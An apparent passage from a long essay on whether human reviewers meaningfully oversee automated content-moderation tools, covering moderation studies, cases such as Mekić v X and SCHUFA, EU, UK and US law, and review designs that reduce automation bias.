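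Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6 percent of all the hateful tweets, and users may have deleted some of the other missing tweets themselves. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hate speech was small and statistically unclear. Violently hateful tweets were no more likely to come down than other hateful tweets, but they were so rare that the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

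Tonneau and colleagues tested several classifiers and GPT-5.1, a language model that they gave no special training for the task. Without human review, every system either missed much of the hate speech or flagged large amounts of acceptable speech. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were rude but did not attack a protected group. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores.

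Of 100,000 tweets, roughly 290 are hateful, and the 3,200 with the highest scores include about 145 of them. A reviewer working through those 3,200 should therefore overrule the software about 95 percent of the time. If she removed them all, she would take down about 21 acceptable tweets for every hateful one, so the tool is useful only if she disagrees with it most of the time.

The researchers then simulated a system in which people review tweets in order of likely hatefulness and early engagement, such as likes and replies. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this system would have prevented 24.5 percent of exposure to hate speech, averaged across six languages. English, French and German users would have seen meaningfully less, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained "effectively unmoderated". A large reduction would have required roughly 1,000 moderators for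 German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

Preventing 80 percent of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's global revenue, assuming wages of $20 an hour adjusted for local prices. For all eight languages, the cost rises to 7.9 percent. Tonneau and colleagues call large reductions financially feasible because the costs for English and German are well below the maximum fines in Britain and Germany. But a company will compare the cost with the fine it expects to pay, and the researchers acknowledge that enforcement has lagged.

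They conclude that hate speech persisted on Twitter because of how the company spent its money, not because of technical limits. This is well supported for Twitter in 2022 but weaker as a case against Meta's current plan, because a model trained on a platform's own policies and past decisions may classify posts much better than GPT-5.1 did without that training. The finding about languages is still hard to dismiss, because a platform can have plenty of reviewers and almost nobody able to question a flag on an Arabic post.

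### What "partly automated" records

When large platforms restrict a post or account, they have to file a statement of reasons in the EU's public DSA Transparency Database. They must state whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements that eight platforms filed in the database's first two months, from late September to late November 2023. The platforms described 61 percent of the decisions as fully automated, 31 percent as partly automated and 8 percent as not automated.

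These shares are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate Meta's shift to language models. Even then, they reflected TikTok more than the industry, because TikTok filed 64 percent of the statements and fully automated most of its decisions. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest mostly chose "partly automated", while YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn reported that people made most decisions without automation. X, formerly Twitter, reported no automated decisions.

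The 31 percent may include decisions in which no person weighed the software's advice, because all four moderators in the earlier example could produce the same entry, whether or not they had watched the Casablanca clip. The form records that both software and a person took part, but it has no field for how long the person looked, what she could see or whether she could have decided otherwise.

A decision labelled "not automated" may not have been made independently of the tool either. Software had found the content in 72 percent of those cases, so the reviewer probably knew that the content had already raised suspicion. Platforms also choose the labels themselves, and their answers may differ so much partly because they interpret the form differently.

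### A father's medical photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in the New York Times in 2022, called him Mark. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material.

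A Google reviewer looked at the flagged material and confirmed that it met the legal definition. Google disabled Mark's account and reported him, and the police opened an investigation. He lost his email, his family photographs and his phone number. He appealed and explained about the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. The police later concluded that he had committed no crime. He sent Google the police report, but Google refused again.

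The reviewer could have rejected the flag, and nothing suggests that she accepted it without checking. Google told the Times that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures. But the picture didn't show the innocent explanation, which was in a message to a doctor. She also had good reason to be cautious, because clearing a real picture of abuse could leave a child in danger.

The people who handled the appeals are harder to excuse, since they had Mark's explanation and later the police findings. They could have corrected the mistake, or asked someone who could. Google defended its decision to a newspaper, and mentioned a video on the account that it considered problematic, but it gave Mark little more than a refusal. The detective who had cleared him couldn't get Google to reconsider.

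### A cartoon in a matching bank

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later. According to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision, a human reviewer had wrongly added the image to a bank of banned pictures, and software then removed posts that matched it.

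Of the people whose copies of the picture the software removed, 215 appealed and 98 percent won, so reviewers overruled the software about 210 times. But the picture stayed in the bank, and the software kept removing new copies until the Board took up the case.

The appeal reviewers were already right almost every time, so they didn't need more courage or better judgement, but each could restore only one post. Whoever managed the bank could have fixed the mistake for everyone. A rule to re-examine any picture after ten successful appeals would have caught it about 200 appeals earlier, and the Board recommended that Meta reassess pictures with high rates of successful appeal. Meta eventually answered to the Board for the mistake, but most people who lost the cartoon had no forum where they could hold Meta to account.

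### The 2025 account bans

In the summer of 2025, many people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had suspended some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with accounts. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had banned them by mistake. Meta had accused some of the people the BBC interviewed of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and they got their accounts back after the BBC contacted Meta's press office.

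Complaints like these can't show how many bans were wrong, since people also complain about justified bans. Nor can they show whether a person confirmed any particular ban. But the restored accounts suggest that somebody at Meta could reverse the decisions, and that the ordinary appeal either hadn't reached that person or hadn't persuaded them. Few banned users know a journalist who could ask Meta about their case, so press inquiries are a poor substitute for an appeal.

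Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It has since disclosed, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that a separate problem, a bug in the last quarter of 2025, more than doubled wrongful enforcement actions for a very brief period. According to the same page, the Oversight Board will review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time. Until then, users who had lost an account rather than a post had no access to the kind of outside review that got the Colombian cartoon restored.

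### Stack Exchange and AI-text detectors

The company that runs Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with elected volunteer moderators, accused its moderators of trusting a tool too much. In December 2022, Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT. In May 2023, the company told moderators to stop removing posts and suspending users merely because they suspected AI use. It said that AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, wrongly flagged too many people.

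The company's worry was reasonable. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers come from a chatbot, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It flags 45 chatbot answers and about 48 human ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

A careful moderator would also struggle to correct those flags. She can check whether a clip glorifies violence by watching it, but an answer about sorting a list may contain nothing that shows whether a machine wrote it. She can look for other signs, such as an invented function or ten long answers posted within five minutes, but many posts have none, and rejecting the flag is then as much a guess as confirming it.

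Many moderators replied that the company had misdescribed them. They said they used detectors alongside other evidence, and that the private instructions went further than the version the company had published. In June they began a strike, and many stopped moderating. The strike ended in August after the two sides negotiated new rules on what evidence moderators could use.

A wrongly suspended user could ask the moderators to reconsider, and they could lift the suspension. The company could change the policy for everyone, and did. Both also had to defend themselves in public, where users could argue with them. It is uncertain how many people the moderators wrongly suspended, so the dispute doesn't establish who was right about the detectors. But unlike Mark or the Colombian cartoonist, an accused user could find out who was responsible for the decision and for the policy behind it.

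### What appeals can and can't measure

Overturn rates are hard to interpret as a measure of how often moderation goes wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), its enforcement precision at the end of the first half of 2026 was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, so roughly nine in every 100 actions on Facebook were mistakes. To use invented appeal rates, suppose that users appeal 40 percent of wrongful removals but only 4 percent of correct ones, and that whoever handles the appeals always decides them correctly.

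| Removal | Number | Share appealed | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| Correct | 910 | 4% | about 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 72 |

Half of the appeals succeed, although only 9 percent of the removals were wrong. Someone who saw only the appeals would think the platform's decisions were no better than chance.

Early in the pandemic, YouTube sent many reviewers home and relied more on software. The Financial Times reported in September 2020 that YouTube removed about 11 million videos that spring, roughly twice the usual number. Users appealed about 320,000 of the removals and won about half. Successful appeals made up about 1.5 percent of all removals, but the true error rate could have been slightly or far higher, depending on how many people with a good case never appealed.

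Independent dispute bodies receive an even less representative set of cases, because users have to find them and persist. Appeals Centre Europe, which considers disputes between EU users and platforms, announced in 2025 that it had made more than 1,500 decisions and had overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of them. But that total includes default decisions, which it made in the user's favour because the platform had failed to supply the content, so they don't show whether the moderator was right.

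A low rate of successful appeals can also mislead. If the people handling appeals defer to the original score, they will uphold many mistakes and the platform will look accurate. Users who expect to lose won't bother to appeal. EFF cites researchers in Arabic-speaking countries who say that paths to remedy have "all but collapsed". A fall in successful appeals could therefore mean that moderation is improving or that people have given up.

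Even if a platform wrongly removes only a tiny share of posts, it can make far more mistakes than its remaining reviewers could examine. Meta has reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Because most posts stay up, nine in 100 removals could still have been wrong. People had also posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1 percent of 100 billion is 100 million.

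### Where reviewers do overrule the tool

Even so, reviewers do disagree with software. One cleared the Pakistani parliament speech after an automated report, and those who handled the Colombian appeals restored the cartoon about 210 times. On Wikipedia, many edits that software flagged stayed in place. So the claim that platform reviewers merely rubber-stamp the software's decisions is too strong, even if many work in conditions that make it hard to do anything else.

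Volunteers can sometimes reject the tool altogether. In August 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested using ChatGPT to give feedback on draft articles. He tried it on one draft, and the feedback misidentified Wikipedia's policies, recommended press releases as sources, which the rules forbid, and suggested sources that didn't exist. Editors rejected the idea (Slashdot, *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal*, 2025). One bad test is weak evidence of how well a newer model would do if given the policies. But the editors could refuse the tool before anyone had to use it, whereas a contractor's moderator gets whatever tool the platform installs.

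LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, also screens new posts for machine-written text. It publishes a list of rejected posts with the reasons, so other users can read them and object if they think the moderators or the detector got it wrong. The list doesn't show how often moderators overrule the detector.

Volunteers can press their disagreement further because they don't depend on the platform for wages. Stack Exchange's moderators stopped work for about two months and helped to rewrite the policy. Paid moderators have also organised. In October 2024 the Communication Workers Union told TBIJ that hundreds of TikTok employees in London were forming a union. Ten months later, TikTok put several hundred British jobs at risk in what it called a reorganisation. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed TikTok workers were still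 fighting the cuts in November 2026.

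## What the law counts as a human decision

How much a reviewer actually decides also affects the legal rights of the person whose post is removed. In Europe, some rights, including the right to ask for a person to look at the case, apply only when a machine makes a decision by itself. If a platform could avoid these rights by having somebody press "confirm", a user whose reviewer never watched the clip would be worse off than a user with no reviewer, because she would lose the right to human review without anyone having looked at her case.

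The woman in Casablanca may have none of these rights, because EU rules on data and platforms mainly protect people in the EU. So suppose her cousin in Brussels posts the same 20-second clip, the software gives it the same score of 0.83, and a moderator confirms the flag.

### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations in the EU use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step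 in. They also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's national data-protection regulators interpreted that word in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). On their reading, a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing them, the decisions are still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the software only makes a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account, the decision is a human one.

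In the earlier example, the moderator who watched the clip and misread the caption made a human decision, though a wrong one. The moderator with ten seconds has the authority to press "reject", but she can't consider all the relevant data because she can't watch the whole clip. Her decision therefore probably counts as solely automated, which is a legal problem for the platform even though the lack of time excuses her.

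A moderator who had plenty of time to watch a clip but didn't play it is harder to classify. The guidelines describe someone who "routinely" applies automated results, so one skipped clip might not matter. A platform whose reviewers skip most clips would have trouble calling their decisions human, even if its training manual requires them to watch every clip.

Wagner argued that the special rules for automated decisions stop applying once a person rubber-stamps the result. Regulators think the rules still apply, so the law as written is better than he feared. But their guidelines don't bind courts and leave a good deal open. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, adds that a person's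 part has to be active, with some "relevance and capacity", but neither document establishes whether a ten-second review is enough.

### A credit score that settled the loan

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered a similar division of work in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency told her what her credit score was and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

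This left OQ with nobody to question. SCHUFA could point to the lender, and the lender couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that applicants would lose the protection of Article 22 if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. They couldn't get an explanation from the agency, because it wouldn't officially have decided anything, or from the bank, because it generally wouldn't have the information.

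A moderation score could count as a decision by the same logic. If reviewers remove almost every post scored 0.83, the score plays the same determining role as SCHUFA's, even though a person approves each removal.

The ruling is a limited guide to moderation. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, so different facts could lead to a different result in another case. The Court also didn't specify how often a person has to follow a score before she "draws strongly" on it. Any fixed figure would be a problem, because frequent agreement can also mean that the tool is usually right.

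SCHUFA also involved two companies, and much of the reasoning concerns the gap that arises when one company uses a score and the other holds the explanation for it. The ruling therefore fits a platform that buys its scores from a vendor better than one that runs its own classifier and can't claim that somebody else has the explanation.

The Court went further on explanations in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. After an automated credit check, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If a company says that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

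### Uber, Ola and a bank's alert

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's decisions to permanently deactivate some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud were solely automated, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains. The drivers had argued that no person meaningfully intervened. Uber replied that a specialist risk team examined such cases, but the court found too little evidence that the team's role was more than symbolic. Uber hadn't made clear what these employees knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

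In a companion case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions. Uber was slow to comply with the order against it. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still owed two drivers a proper explanation and had accrued €584,000 in penalties.

A court in The Hague reached the opposite result in a case involving the online bank Bunq. The bank's software had flagged a customer's payment without human involvement. According to A&O Shearman's *Dutch The Hague court upholds bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*, Bunq explained that its employees had decided to investigate and had carried out the investigation. The court concluded that Article 22 didn't apply.

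In each of these cases, software raised a suspicion and the company said that people took over. The cases differ mainly in how convincingly each company could describe what its people did. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules, so a platform that can't show what its reviewers considered is in a weak position. Under the guidelines, organisations should record how far people are involved in a decision, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of a system.

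The Uber and Ola rulings may matter less for a single deleted post, such as the clip the cousin in Brussels lost, than for a driver who loses access to Uber. The driver loses income, which is plainly a significant effect.

### Mekić's account on X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD student and entrepreneur, posted on X about an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. His post linked to a news article about criticism of the plan and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post as a possible violation of the company's rules on child exploitation and restricted his account, which stopped appearing in searches. People call this a shadowban because the platform doesn't tell the user. Mekić found out when other users said they couldn't find him. Five days after the post, X reviewed the case, decided the restriction was a mistake and lifted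 it, again without telling him.

In the data-protection case, one of two that Mekić brought, X argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the parameters of its detection system. The Amsterdam district court rejected this argument because no person took part in deciding to restrict his account (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). In the court's view, human intervention requires a person who assesses the restriction, has the power to change it and considers all the relevant information.

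The court also found that the effect on Mekić was significant, because he used the account for work and being harder to find affected his livelihood. The court was also concerned about what would have happened if X had reported him to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, though X denied doing so.

X is wrong about who made the decision, but its argument is partly right about who is responsible. Under Davies's law, the people who chose the system's parameters are accountable for what it does because they can change it. But they hadn't considered Mekić's post, and a user can have a right to human review even when it is clear which humans are to blame for the software.

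The court accepted that X has a responsibility to protect its platform and could limit Mekić's account while it investigated, and it didn't forbid automated restrictions. But X had wrongly left Mekić uninformed. The court ordered X to explain the automated decision and hand over other data, including his entries in Guano, an internal log of actions on accounts, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay.

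According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X supplied some of the information in August 2024. X blacked out large parts of the Guano notes as trade secrets. On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give Mekić extensive access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). The judges had read the uncensored notes and reviewed X's objections section by section. Most of those objections failed because X cited general rather than concrete risks, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold its employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots.

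### A Belgian politician's page

A month before the first Mekić ruling, the Court of Appeal in Ghent applied Article 22 to Facebook. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, reports that in 2021 Meta deleted several posts by a Belgian politician, put warnings on his page and reduced how many people saw it, citing hate speech and other violations. Meta could show human intervention for only one of these sanctions.

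The court decided that deleting the politician's posts and adding warnings didn't affect him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The shadowban did, because a politician depends on reaching people. Meta could in principle have relied on the exception for contracts, since it has to enforce its terms to keep users safe. But that exception requires human intervention and a way to contest the decision, and Meta had given him neither.

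One of the deleted posts, which showed the victim of a terrorist attack, resembles the Casablanca clip. The court held that Facebook's rules prohibit endorsing such events or showing them without context but allow posts that condemn them, so Meta was wrong to remove it.

The cousin in Brussels could use that part of the ruling, but the rest helps her less. If deleting a politician's post doesn't affect him significantly, deleting hers probably doesn't affect her significantly either, and Article 22 wouldn't give her a right to human review. The court did hold the other sanctions unlawful, because Meta hadn't properly told users about its automated decisions, but it stressed that its judgment doesn't automatically apply to other disputes over Facebook's rules. The politician received damages for the advertising he had needed to reach his own followers, and the court accepted that the warnings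 had probably harmed his reputation.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024, fills much of this gap. Its rules cover ordinary removals, and the user doesn't have to prove a significant effect.

Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether software found the post, any use of automation in making the decision, and how to complain. The cousin should therefore learn that a classifier flagged her clip, but the platform doesn't have to tell her that the moderator had ten seconds to review it.

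Mekić's other lawsuit tested this duty. X said it had sent him three messages. In one, it promised that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases". In another, from January 2024, it acknowledged a temporary restriction but didn't explain its extent or how he could challenge it. The Court of Amsterdam (2024), the same district court under its English name, held that none of the messages met the requirements. X also objected that it handles too many posts to explain every restriction. The judge replied that a platform's size is no excuse, and that the law requires more of very large platforms.

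X had also broken Article 12, which requires a contact point that users can reach (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). Mekić had asked for $1.87, his estimate of what he had paid for the days when the service didn't work properly. Leerssen (2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*) believes this was the first award of damages under the Act.

Article 20 matters most for reviewers. Users have at least six months to complain about a removal, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Very small companies are exempt. The first decision can be fully automated, so a person must be involved only if the user complains. Meta's 2026 plan keeps people for final decisions on disabled accounts, but in the EU, Article 20 also requires human involvement in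 complaints about single posts.

The Act's wording leaves room for rubber-stamping. A qualified supervisor could oversee a team that handles thousands of complaints a day, and the Act doesn't define "solely". A court could borrow the GDPR test and ask whether anyone with the power to restore the clip had considered all the relevant facts. If the reviewer upheld the removal because the score was still 0.83, the platform would fail that test, even though its records would name a person at every step of the complaint.

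Article 15 requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. According to Drolsbach and Pröllochs, the largest platforms report every six months and must also describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills.

Reviewers who defer to automated tools can make these error rates look better than they are, because a platform that counts a flag as wrong only when a reviewer rejects it will leave out every mistake the reviewers confirmed. The largest platforms also have to break their accuracy figures down by the official languages of EU countries, but Arabic isn't one of them, so a platform could comply fully without anyone learning how often its tools misread a caption like the cousin's.

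### How far regulators have enforced it

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems broke the Act because they didn't let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta disagreed, and the view isn't a final decision. If the cousin can't explain in her appeal that her caption condemns the beating, the reviewer may have little to consult except the clip and the original score.

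The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other matters, namely misleading blue check marks, poor records of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data.

People have also gone to national courts without waiting for the Commission. In October 2025 the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom won a case in Amsterdam over how hard Meta had made it to keep a feed that isn't based on profiling. Meta appealed but changed its design for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). The case did not concern reviewers, but it shows that a court order can change a setting for a whole country, whereas Mekić's rulings got him his own data.

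Lawsuits are a slow way to find out whether a person made a decision. Mekić first asked X for his data in October 2023 and was still in court in April 2026. He was researching automated decision-making for his doctorate, and few other users would have known what to ask for.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK version with new Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles were not yet in force in late January 2026, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* now lists the old article as repealed and replaced.

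The new text puts the regulators' idea into the statute. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. This makes it harder for a British platform to argue that any click by a person is enough human involvement.

The Act is looser in other ways. It allows most significant decisions to be fully automated as long as the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data revealing someone's political opinions or religion. Those limits could cover some moderation of political posts, though a platform would probably argue that it was checking the post for violence, not for the user's politics.

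Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out ten-second reviews or to declare them meaningful. If they declared them meaningful, the reviewer would count as a decision-maker in law, even with no more time for each review.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, applied the earlier rules to platforms in its February 2024 guidance on content moderation. A platform has to work out whether its moderation decisions are solely automated and whether they affect users significantly, for instance by removing videos that somebody earns a living from. Under this guidance, a professional video-maker would have a stronger claim than the cousin over the same clip. The ICO has been revising its advice since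 the new Act, and its page *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* is marked as under review and may change.

### Why the EU's AI Act mostly misses moderation

The EU's 2024 AI Act describes a competent reviewer in more detail than any of the other laws. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

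But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which are AI built into regulated products and AI for uses on a list that includes hiring, credit, policing, border control and the courts. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, but systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance are. If a contractor used AI to score its moderators, the Act could require proper human oversight of that software, but it would require none for the classifier whose flags they confirm.

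The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for the listed uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The delay makes little difference to a platform's reviewers, since the duties wouldn't apply to their flags on either date.

### The United States

Under American law, it mostly doesn't matter whether a person made a moderation decision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post, and also protects them when they act in good faith to restrict material they consider objectionable. Both protections apply whether an employee, a classifier or nobody reviewed the post. A platform can generally use software alone to remove an American user's clip, without owing the user a human review or a statement of reasons.

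Whether a human made a moderation decision may also matter for platforms' own constitutional rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment can protect. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether this would still be true if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left the tool to determine what counted as hateful, since perhaps no human would then have made an expressive choice. Platforms might therefore want human reviewers because they could strengthen the platforms' legal defence, which is a different motive from catching mistakes.

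In criminal cases, whether evidence is admissible can depend on whether a person looked at it. *United States v. Wilson* (2021) began when Luke Wilson attached four images to a Gmail message. Google's software matched their hashes to those of images that employees had already viewed and classified as child sexual abuse material. Google reported Wilson automatically, without any employee opening his files. The report reached an investigator in San Diego, who opened them without a warrant.

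The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant for a search, but they may repeat a private company's search without one, as long as they don't go beyond it. The government argued that the investigator had seen only what Google already knew. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It found that the police had gone further than Google, because Google's report gave a general category, while opening the files revealed exactly what each image showed. The court threw out the evidence and Wilson's conviction.

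The government couldn't rely on a person having viewed another copy of the picture, much as X couldn't rely on the people who had set its parameters. Both courts asked what a person had done in the particular case, but they were answering very different questions. *Wilson* limits what the police can do and gives users no rights against Google. American courts also disagree on it. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had allowed similar searches. In 2024 the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that the police needed a warrant, but it still let the evidence in because they had acted in good faith.

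In *Wilson*, as under Article 22, a person's involvement would have reduced the user's legal protection. If a Google moderator had opened the four images before the report went out, the investigator could probably have looked at them without a warrant. A two-second glance might have been enough, because the Fourth Amendment question is what the employee saw, not how carefully she made a decision about it.

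### Who is liable, and what follows for the reviewer

The European rules described here all place the duty on the organisation. The GDPR holds the "controller" liable, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, and a breach of Article 22 can cost up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employee who follows instructions isn't a controller. The DSA likewise addresses the provider of the service. The courts in Amsterdam and Ghent issued their orders against Uber, Ola, X and Meta, and didn't require any individual reviewer to pay or explain anything.

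Mekić's appeal comes closest to identifying individual employees. X's log could have shown him which employees had dealt with his account, but the court let X withhold their names because these were other people's personal data. Mekić had already said he wasn't interested in the names. He wanted to know what X's systems had recorded about him, which the company could disclose without exposing anyone to public anger.

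It makes practical sense to hold the company liable because it can pay damages, holds the records, and can change both the cut-off and the quota. These reasons would apply even if the moderator had been careless, just as a hospital may have to compensate a patient whether or not the surgeon was at fault. So the moderator's legal immunity doesn't settle whether she owes the cousin an explanation.

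A ruling that a decision was "solely automated" does not clear the reviewers involved. A court might rule that way because reviewers had ten seconds to judge a 20-second clip, and the ruling would then be good evidence that they lacked the control that blame requires. But it might rule the same way if reviewers had two minutes and habitually didn't play the clip. The platform would be just as liable, but those reviewers would have abdicated their responsibility to review the clip.

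A ruling that a decision was human does not establish that the reviewer was to blame. A moderator who watches a clip twice but misreads one word has made a human decision in every sense the law recognises, and may deserve no blame. Fining the company also does not establish who inside it was at fault. Shareholders bear the cost, and the manager who set a ten-second quota for reviews may never have to explain it unless the company makes her.

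## Ways of reviewing that keep someone answerable

A company can make human review more than a formality by changing what reviewers see, what they expect to have to explain and what the company records about their work. These practices all assume that reviewers have time to watch the content, so they don't help a moderator who has ten seconds for a 20-second clip.

### Deciding before seeing the score

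The simplest change is to hide the tool's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. She watches the Casablanca clip with no label beside it and chooses "keep" or "remove". Her screen then shows "violent content, 0.83", and she can change her decision. She still knows that something about the post looked suspicious, because it is in her queue, but she can't copy the tool's verdict when she makes her first decision.

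This also improves the record. If a moderator thinks the clip should stay up but confirms the flag anyway, an ordinary log shows only that she agreed with the tool. A log that included her first judgment would show "keep" followed by "remove", and a supervisor could ask why she switched. She might have a good reason, such as evidence that the tool reads these captions better than she does.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, including one in which they make their own decision before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less.

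The main drawback is that reviewing takes longer, since the reviewer may have to consider a post twice. A platform could limit this by hiding the score on only a random tenth of posts. That sample would also supply the independent judgements the platform needs to check whether the tool is still accurate.

### Arguments for both verdicts

Another way to weaken a tool's influence is to show reviewers arguments for both sides. Wang and colleagues gave some of their raters two short GPT-3 arguments about each tweet, one that it was hateful and one that it was not. One-sided arguments had moved average ratings by as much as half a point on the five-point scale. With both arguments, the averages hardly changed, at 3.14 instead of 3.16 for non-hateful tweets and 3.97 instead of 3.96 for hateful ones.

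An average can stay the same while people's judgments shift in opposite directions, and many tweets got a different majority verdict with explanations than without them. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because each came from a new panel of three. Fewer verdicts changed when GPT-3 argued both sides step by step.

Those longer pairs averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the short ones. At 240 words a minute, they take about 43 seconds to read, more than Álvaro, the moderator in Bogotá, had for an entire video. Of the 300 people who received the longer pairs, 69 never scrolled to the end. Wang and colleagues suspect that some people read only the first argument, which was for "hateful". When the researchers excluded those 69, even fewer verdicts changed, though the people who remained may have been more careful.

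Two-sided arguments are therefore better suited to appeals than to a fast queue. A platform that uses them should also vary which side comes first. If the reviewer upholds the removal of the Casablanca clip, she can tell the woman why she rejected the best case for restoring it.

### Expecting to explain a decision

People may also check a tool more carefully if they know they will have to justify what they did. Much of the evidence comes from simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

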